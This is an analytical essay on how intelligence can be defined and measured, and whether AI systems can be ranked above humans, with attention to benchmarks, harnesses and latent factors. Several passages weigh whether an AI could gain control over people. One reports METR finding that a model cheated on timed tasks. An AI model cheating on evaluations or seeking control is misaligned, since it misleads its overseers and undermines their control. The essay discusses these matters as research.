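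Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. This is because if two agents would ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. A system can therefore lead in every column, as System B does, only if the table omits most of the possible columns. People who say that an AI is better than humans at everything are relying on a list of tasks, even if they haven't written it down.

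No program can calculate K for every environment, so testers have to use approximations. *SuperARC*, for example, tests how well models compress and predict data, and avoids questions written with human answers in mind. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, allows that testers might restrict the tasks to those of current or future human interest. This would make the score more relevant but bring back the choice that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid. The paper also points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. The fair comparison is therefore between AIXI and the method developers use to train a model, or between the trained model and a copy of AIXI that has learned from the same data.

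### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, based his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) on the difference between having a skill and being able to learn one. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it was to generalise. Prior knowledge is what the system had before it started learning the task, whether from evolution or from programmers, and experience is the practice it got. Generalisation is harder the more the test differs from the practice. Chollet's formula gives a system more credit for handling unfamiliar cases and less if it needed a lot of prior knowledge or practice to do so.

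A highly skilled model can rank low under this definition. Suppose a student plays a new board game well after ten games, while a program needs ten million games and then beats the student every time. The program is more skilled, but the student learned far more efficiently from experience. Chollet worried that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may reflect the training more than the system's ability to handle something new.

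Learning efficiency doesn't provide a ranking on its own, because learning curves can cross. Suppose one system reaches 70 points at a task after 5 hours but never gets past 75, while another takes 500 hours to reach 70 but gets to 95 after 5,000. The first system is a hundred times quicker if 70 is good enough, but only the second can do the task if it requires 90. Chollet deals with this by setting a skill threshold for each task. He also weights each task by how much people value being good at it. His measure therefore yields a total order, but again only once someone has chosen the tasks, thresholds and weights.

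Measuring prior knowledge is difficult too, particularly for humans, who inherit the results of a very long evolution. Chollet therefore built the first ARC-AGI benchmark from puzzles that need only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. But a score on them is good evidence of efficient learning only if testers know how much practice a model has had on similar puzzles.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as skill at a task and treats the ability to move on to new tasks as a separate dimension. In one experiment it cites, pigeons learned to classify slides of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. Under Ng's definition, the pigeons are intelligent at that task, whatever else they can't do. A language model can also be intelligent at the tasks it does well, even if its developers have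 fixed its internal settings so that it can no longer learn.

Both skill and learning efficiency matter for the domination claim. An AI that needed a billion examples to become persuasive is as worrying to talk to as an equally persuasive one that needed ten. But people who noticed an AI trying to gain control would change their passwords, procedures and plans, and a system that learned slowly would have trouble keeping up. A low score on Chollet's measure is therefore somewhat reassuring about a long contest, but much less so about a short one.

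### Human abilities as the yardstick

Most proposals for measuring progress towards AGI start with what people can do. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by performance and separately classed them as narrow or general. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rates the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging.

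The two gradings together give only a partial order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots were general but only emerging, so neither ranks above the other. The levels also don't measure how far apart systems are. A percentile measures how many people a system beats but not by how much, and the top level covers both a system slightly better than the best human and one that is vastly better. The scale therefore can't show whether a system would "far surpass" humans, as Good put it.

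Using percentiles answers one common objection. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on how to combine their abilities. "The 50th percentile of skilled adults" is much more definite, but the choice of group still matters a lot. *From AGI to ASI* uses the Competent level to explain its notion of AGI, which it describes as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The median human level is a much lower standard for a task like translating a contract from Finnish, which skilled translators do professionally and the median person can't do at all.

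*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the human profile more explicit. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of cognitive abilities that psychologists built from decades of human test results. The test covers ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and 100% represents the human level. Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* reports that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%, with strong results in language and knowledge but zero for long-term memory storage. Both models predate 2026, so their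 scores are more useful as examples of how the measure works than as a description of current AI.

Adding up the ten domain scores puts all systems in a single order, and publishing the separate scores lets readers see strengths and weaknesses that the total doesn't show. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store new memories would get 90%, although a person who couldn't store new memories would need constant care. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this kind of average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He proposes using a range of averages, some of which penalise imbalance heavily.

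The choice of average can reverse a ranking even if every domain has the same weight. Suppose one system scores 90 and 10 in two domains and another scores 45 in both. The first system leads 50 to 45 on the ordinary average but trails 30 to 45 on the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Fourati combines many such means into one score, and on his measure GPT-5 drops from 58% to about 24%.

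Neither figure is right for every purpose. The penalty makes sense if an ability is essential and the system can't replace it. But a model that can't store memories may be able to keep notes in a file and read them back. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. Someone assessing whether an AI could gain control needs to know how well the notes work, because a missing human ability isn't much protection if the AI can easily replace it.

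The profile has other limits for this purpose. Its scale stops at the human level, so a system at 100% might be far beyond people in some domains without the score showing it. Persuasion has no domain of its own, and planning is only a part of on-the-spot reasoning. The domains also come from studies of people, so an AI gets no credit for abilities that people lack, such as making thousands of exact copies of itself. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), one of the most thorough attacks on ranking by intelligence, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard for general intelligence. Apes presumably have some, and human strengths are just as particular as theirs. People learn languages easily, for example, but find abstract logic hard. The point about apes is a fair objection to a definition of AGI, but it matters less for the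 domination claim, because humans are the ones who would lose control.

People can also agree on all ten of a system's scores and still disagree about whether it has human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, who think that AI already has it, argued in *Nature* that fair comparisons have to avoid bias towards humans, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Someone who follows Hendrycks and colleagues would count a complete inability to store memories against a model, while someone who follows Chen could reply that intelligence doesn't have to include every human ability.

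### A bar set by tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI* defines an artificial superintelligence as, at the least, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. That is at least a hundred thousand years of expert work, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system would also have to finish sooner, perhaps ten times as fast. It would have to meet both requirements on virtually all the tasks that interest people, so AlphaFold doesn't qualify. Neither does a system that only matches human experts across the board, which the paper places somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

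The experts in the comparison may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no AI could ever pass. The paper also considers avoiding this problem by calling an AI superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. It rejects that definition because the bar might be much higher, and because the definition could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed to decide what the AI should be used for.

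This definition comes closer than the others to "smarter than all of us together". It sets a threshold on each task and needs weights only to decide how many failures "virtually all" permits. It also deals sensibly with groups that are sometimes worse than their best member, because the human score is whatever a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, including by handing the problem to one brilliant person.

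But nobody can run the test. Researchers would have to estimate what tens of thousands of experts would have achieved, perhaps from the history of fields of about that size. That may work for proving theorems or designing drugs, which leave a record, but it is hard to imagine what the estimate would be for winning an election or running a country. Freezing technology in 2010 also makes the bar less informative about whether people could control an AI. People resisting an AI would have the tools of their own time, including other AI systems, so a superintelligence by this definition might still lose to them. An AI that fell far short of the bar might also win against people who were badly organised or didn't notice what it was doing.

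### Objections to any single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is a mistake to place it on a scale and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, and squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, each good at different things, instead of one machine that ranks above everyone.

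But "meaningless" is too strong, because a system could still lead in every dimension, as System B does. If Kelly thinks that design trade-offs rule this out, he would have to show that they do so for the abilities that matter for control. People couldn't resist a system just because it was bad at an unrelated task, such as remembering where acorns are.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more carefully by imagining a model that divides thinking into types of task, weights each type, scores a system on each and combines the scores. One such model might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible model will always give a very different result. They therefore treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which is a matter of degree along an enormous number of dimensions. They call human intelligence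 familiar and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any person would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel support this with research on image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Changes too small for people to see can cause a classifier to make a ridiculous mistake. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this finding in response to some critics who have taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. They also compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. So neither one absurd error nor one excellent exam result shows how capable a model is overall.

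If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, people who dismiss the danger from AI need to revise their views as much as people who warn about it. Someone who waits for a system with a humanlike set of abilities before taking superintelligence seriously may wait too long. They credit this warning to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI may never be like a normal human in every respect, because by the time it loses its last weakness, it will have been far ahead in other areas for years.

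Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument from Model X and Model Y is strongest when the score has no stated purpose. A purpose can give researchers a way to choose the weights. Doctors, for example, combine age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking into a single estimate of a patient's risk of heart disease, using weights that researchers fitted to records of which patients became ill. A score for an AI's ability to gain control could in principle be weighted the same way, but there are no records of AI systems taking over. The best available substitutes are smaller outcomes, such as whether a system completes a long project or changes somebody's mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single number loses much information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. Researchers can measure these correlations in AI systems, and some have used them to fit a common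 scale.

Majumdar gives the objection a mathematical form. On his definition, the statement that a system is generally intelligent is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computing power. He also proves that a system can qualify as an AGI under one mix of tasks but not under a slightly different one.

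How worrying this is depends on what "slightly different" means. Suppose an AGI has to score at least 80 out of 100 on 95% of tasks, and a system reaches that score on exactly 95% of them. If one task in a hundred is replaced, and the system passed the old task but fails the new one, it loses the AGI label even though its average score drops by at most one point. The problem is more serious if every task changes a little, because the average could fall sharply too. For example, a model might solve a set of problems as they are usually worded but fail when someone rewords them.

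Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify in every case whether a system is an AGI, even when a system checks itself. Similar results hold for almost every interesting fact about what programs do, including whether they ever stop running, yet software developers still find many faults by testing. Likewise, researchers can still estimate how well a particular system does on a specified mix of tasks.

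Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, would drop generality as a goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people aren't general either. Humans evolved to be good at what mattered for survival, and they overlook the rest. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with what they have.

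Both sides may be right about different properties, since a capacity that would need unlimited memory is little guide to what someone can do in a limited time. The paper's objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker. It rejects their definition as not feasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. That would be a good reason not to make a high score the goal of AI research, but a scale can rank agents even if none of them gets near the top. The paper also calls definitions based on human performance inconsistent because humans aren't general, but this objection is mostly about the word "general".

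Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the goal of an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, though someone would still have to decide what is important. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes the AGI goal, but on the grounds that it makes it harder for researchers to explain why their aims are worthwhile. Neither proposal would do much to reassure someone worried about domination. An AI that could learn to beat people at anything important would in time have about as wide a lead over humans as most versions of the claim require, whether or not anyone called it general.

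### Arrow's theorem and tests that disagree

One way to avoid weights is to forget about the size of a lead and ask only which agent did better on each test. The tests then work like voters in an election, with agents as the candidates. Here is an invented case with three agents:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A | B | C |
| Negotiating | B | C | A |
| Running a shop | C | A | B |

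A does better than B on two of the three tests, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Majority voting goes round in a circle and ranks nobody first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't fully solve the problem. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, concerns procedures for turning individual rankings into a single collective one. For tests and agents, the conditions are these:

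- The procedure works for any rankings the tests might produce, and always returns a complete ranking with no circles.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the final ranking (unanimity).
- Whether A ends up above B depends only on how each test ranks those two (independence).
- No single test decides every comparison regardless of the others (no dictator).

If there are at least three agents and a finite number of tests, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

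Independence is the condition people are most likely to question. A leaderboard that averages each model's position across tests violates it, because entering a third model can change the positions of the first two by different amounts and reverse their order. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies similar conditions to automated systems that serve many users, explains that without independence, someone can change how two options rank by adding or removing a third. An AI company could do this by entering a weak model that makes a rival look worse.

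Alexander applied the theorem directly to intelligence. In his version, each environment counts as a vote that agent A is more intelligent, that agent B is, or that they are equal, depending on which earned more reward there. A dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison. Alexander had already shown that an agent could match any score in a single environment while ignoring everything it observed.

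His solution requires infinitely many environments. He uses an ultrafilter, a rule for which groups of environments are large enough to win a vote. For any group, either it or the group of all remaining environments wins, but never both, and the overlap of two winning groups also wins. Mathematicians have proved that some ultrafilters let no single environment win on its own, which gives a ranking with no circles and no dictator. But the proofs are indirect, and nobody can write down an example. The result shows that such a ranking is possible in principle, but it doesn't help someone who has twenty benchmarks.

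Alexander also notes that Arrow's theorem might not fully apply, because it lets voters rank candidates in any way, whereas the votes of environments in different comparisons are linked. He suspects this would be hard to exploit. A similar point may be more useful with real tests. If the same systems tend to do well on all of them, circles like the one in the table will be rare.

Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use scores instead of ranks. The theorem applies to procedures that use only whether A beat B, not by how much. A simple sum of numerical scores satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. *Welfarist Control Design* states its versions of these two conditions for numerical costs and derives its rankings from a numerical function of those costs. Legg and Hutter's measure also avoids the theorem, because it adds up expected rewards. But adding up scores again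 requires a choice of weights, which voting was supposed to remove.

We could also settle for the partial order that ability profiles give without weights. It satisfies unanimity and independence and never produces cycles. It leaves A, B and C unranked, which seems right in that example.

The domination claim may not need a complete ranking of three or more agents, since it compares an AI with humanity. A majority of tests can't rank two candidates in a circle, though someone still has to choose which tests count. But humanity includes surgeons, generals and diplomats, and ranking the AI alongside one of each can produce circles again. Taking the best human score on each test, as Carlsmith does, turns humanity into a single candidate stronger than any real person. An AI that beat that candidate on every test would rank above humans under any procedure that respects unanimity, and people could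 then dispute only whether the tests were fair and well chosen.

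## Scoring AI systems and humans on one scale

To find out whether a real AI system beats the best human score on every test, researchers must choose the tasks, people and test conditions. If the system wins on some tests and loses on others, they also need a scale that combines the results. Any of these choices can change whether the system or the humans rank higher.

| Step | Main options | Sign that something has gone wrong |
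|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | Exam questions, puzzles, games, samples of real work | Small changes of wording move the score, or the marking rejects correct answers |
| Choose the humans | Average adults, educated non-specialists, specialists, the best in the world, teams | The "human" score comes from a handful of people, or from different kinds of people on different tests |
| Fix the conditions | Time, tools, memory, number of attempts, money, rules on cheating | The score changes a lot when the model stays the same and only the software around it changes |
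| Fit a scale | A plain average, a common factor, a formula for ability and difficulty | Specialists come out below untrained people |
| Check the fit | Predict scores that the fitting didn't use, and study the misses | The misses form a pattern, such as one company's models always beating the prediction at coding |
| Report the uncertainty | Repeat the runs, change the sample of tasks, try other scoring rules | Another reasonable scoring rule gives a result far outside the error bars |

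### Tasks that favour one side

Researchers can settle a comparison in advance by choosing the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The puzzles are therefore useful for identifying what AI still lacks, but they aren't a fair sample of mental work. GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, has the opposite bias. Highly educated people working outside their own field scored 22% on it, less than the 25% or so they would have got by guessing among the four options.

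Marking errors cause a different problem. SWE-bench Verified tests a model's repairs to 500 real faults in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct repairs, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Bad tests would lower a good human programmer's score, while leaked problems raise a model's score but not the human's, so nobody can correct the results by adding or subtracting a few points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

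A model's score can also depend on irrelevant details of a question's wording. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem can usually still solve it when the names change. If a model can't, its score partly reflects how familiar the wording is.

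### Which people stand for humans

Companies defining AGI tend to refer to "humans" without specifying which ones. As Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the word could mean the best person at each task, a randomly selected person or an average of everybody, and in some discussions it seems to mean all of humanity collectively.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects published human scores for widely used benchmarks, some of which come from very few people. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the score for educated non-specialists (40%) came from one computer science doctoral student, and the score for top performers (90%) came from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPQA Diamond has two scores for specialists, 81% and 70%, from different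 groups of people with or working towards doctorates. Whether a model that scores 75% outperforms human experts therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

Human team scores need a comparable AI score. The human score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is 35%. Forty mathematics undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and a problem counted as solved if any team solved it. The nearest equivalent for a model is the share of problems it solves at least once in several attempts, rather than its average score.

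The lab also cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons with AI. A baseline for the domination claim would need to include the people who defend banks, power grids and armies. These are mostly specialists working in teams, so beating paid volunteers on a website is weak evidence of how a model would compare with them.

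### Memory, tools and cheating

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, consists of small visual games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what their actions do, what they control and what counts as winning, and then use that knowledge on harder levels. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and two sets of 55 that the organisers don't release for general use.

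*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores an AI on each level by dividing the "upper-median" human's number of actions by the AI's number and squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model can write a hundred pages of it before each move without lowering its score.

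So the percentage depends on both how many levels a model finishes and how efficiently it finishes them. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by finishing fewer levels as efficiently as people do.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose release in September revived the argument about AGI, has two scores on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep when it uses the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The 99.9% result cost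 about $19,000, and the 62.7% result cost about $26,000.

Reasoning effort mattered less than memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had noticed something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

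Both scores are legitimate, but they suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's models alike. The Provider Adapter is closer to a fair comparison with humans, who play the games with their memories intact. It is also closer to what matters for the domination claim, since anyone using a powerful model would give it the best memory available. But results from different harnesses shouldn't be compared with each other. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

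There is also disagreement about what the score measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If that is right, a model that plans well could still do badly because it has trouble reading the grid.

The rules on cheating can matter even more than the harness. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. The model itself may finish much sooner. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures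 gives a longer horizon.

Hours have a true zero, so the figures can be compared as ratios. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. At that pace, the choice of rule makes a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress. METR had also warned in May that its tasks don't give reliable readings above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are well above that.

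An employer should count a model's cheating as failure, because the work didn't get done. Someone worried about losing control of AI has less reason to ignore the cheating, since getting around the rules is also an ability. But a model that cheats on a very long task hasn't shown that it could do the task.

### What the g factor measures in people

Many comparisons between AI and humans assume that a single quantity underlies the scores. The best evidence for such a quantity is *g* in humans, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 and Pinker compared to horsepower. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent factor, and they infer it from scores that rise and fall together.

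A common estimate of *g* is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores. It also cites findings that the *g* factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance.

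That makes *g* a robust statistical regularity, but it may not be a single capacity in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested instead that test scores correlate because each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 even though none of the skills is general.

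On either explanation, *g* describes how people differ from each other, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. Almost everyone can learn a language, for example, so that ability does little to distinguish one person from another, even though it is a large part of what distinguishes people from chimpanzees.

Krakauer notes that researchers have found evidence of a *g* factor in mice too. It compares mice only with other mice, so scoring highest on it doesn't make a mouse more intelligent than an average person. To put both species on one scale, researchers would need tasks that measure the same thing in both, and the same is true of people and machines. The first step of the domination argument says that humans control other animals because humans are more intelligent. That is a claim about a difference between species, so *g* gives it little support,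 because *g* comes from variation within one species.

### A common factor among language models

Several groups have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Kearns reviews three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ruan and colleagues (2024), that report how much of the variation such a factor explains. Krakauer adds a small sample of his own.

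| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that the largest factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of the variance that the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and a few similar tests will have more in common than many varied ones. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a broad set of recent benchmarks, the first component captured about half the variance. But models that do well on one benchmark clearly tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds. Because the benchmarks agree this much, the circular rankings described in the discussion of Arrow's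 theorem should be fairly rare among AI models.

It is less clear what the factor is. Part of it is probably progress over time. Krakauer points out that later models are better than early ones at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations whatever the cause, and Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. He suggests that the general factor is splitting up as models specialise, but says the sample is too small to confirm this. With four models, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance and would usually explain more than half by chance alone, so the drop is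 only a hint that the factor is splitting up.

Model size may also explain the dominant factor. Kearns argues that the factor largely stands in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When he let capabilities depend on size in his statistical model, it fitted the data better and the dominant factor disappeared. But size explained only about 25% of the variation in the factor that Ilić and Gignac found. If larger models are better at nearly everything, a factor that tracks size is still useful for ranking them, even if "general intelligence" is a poor name for it.

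Why abilities rise together matters more for the domination claim. Epoch AI's post describes two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The post finds some evidence for the contingent case in a weaker second component of the scores, called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models that score high on this component tend to be good at computer tasks that take many steps and bad at vision and advanced mathematics.

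In the deep world, a company that trained a model to write software could unintentionally make it very good at persuasion or military strategy too. In the contingent world, the model would gain those abilities only if somebody trained it for them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies are trying to train models for almost everything.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

No single benchmark works for long. The first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 is substantially more capable, and today's best models would all score close to 100% on older tests. Ho and colleagues deal with this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The formula is

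expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, α, controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 95%.

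A computer calculates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Only the difference between C and D appears in the formula, so adding ten to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the result. Doubling them all and halving the slopes doesn't change it either. The index is therefore at best an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

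Even the claim that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in capability depends on the formula. Let c stand for e^C and d for e^D. With a slope of 1, the expected score becomes c / (c + d), which gives the same predictions, but a step of one unit on the old scale now multiplies c by about 2.7. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which is linear growth on the old scale and exponential growth of 73% a year on the new one. Benchmark scores fit both descriptions equally well. The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection more broadly and compares the index with IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the size of the steps. The index can support the claim that one model ranks above another. It gives much weaker support to claims about how far AI is ahead or whether progress is speeding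 up, and Good's "far surpass" and Chalmers's AI++ depend on claims of that kind.

The formula fits reasonably well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% in those with more than 25. But some of its errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

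The index also still depends on weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark counts roughly twice if someone splits it into two halves of similar difficulty. The index therefore gives more weight to whatever benchmark designers test often, and Ho and colleagues think its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Putting humans on the index

The formula cannot represent an agent that passes hard tests and fails easy ones. Suppose an agent scores 20% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and 90% on a hard one with a difficulty of 3. The formula gives a score above 50% on the hard benchmark only if the agent's capability is above 3, and a score below 50% on the easy one only if its capability is below 0. No number meets both conditions, whatever the slopes are. With slopes of 1, the best fit is a capability of about 4.7, which predicts a score of 99% on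 the easy benchmark, where the agent scored 20%.

Humans are agents of this kind, because the index measures difficulty by how AI models perform. Average people score 77% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles and 35% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Language models mastered MMLU well before those puzzles, so people score higher on the test that is harder for models.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the scale anyway, by entering groups of humans into the data as if they were models. With all the benchmarks included, the average human ranked above specialists with doctorates. Much of this error came from missing data. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions that used to be hard for AI, and had tested specialists mainly on difficult science. The lab then filled some gaps by assuming that specialists would get full marks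 wherever average people scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high.

The lab then removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI, and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. This produced a sensible order:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Educated non-specialist | 1.54 |
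| Specialist | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of specialists | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

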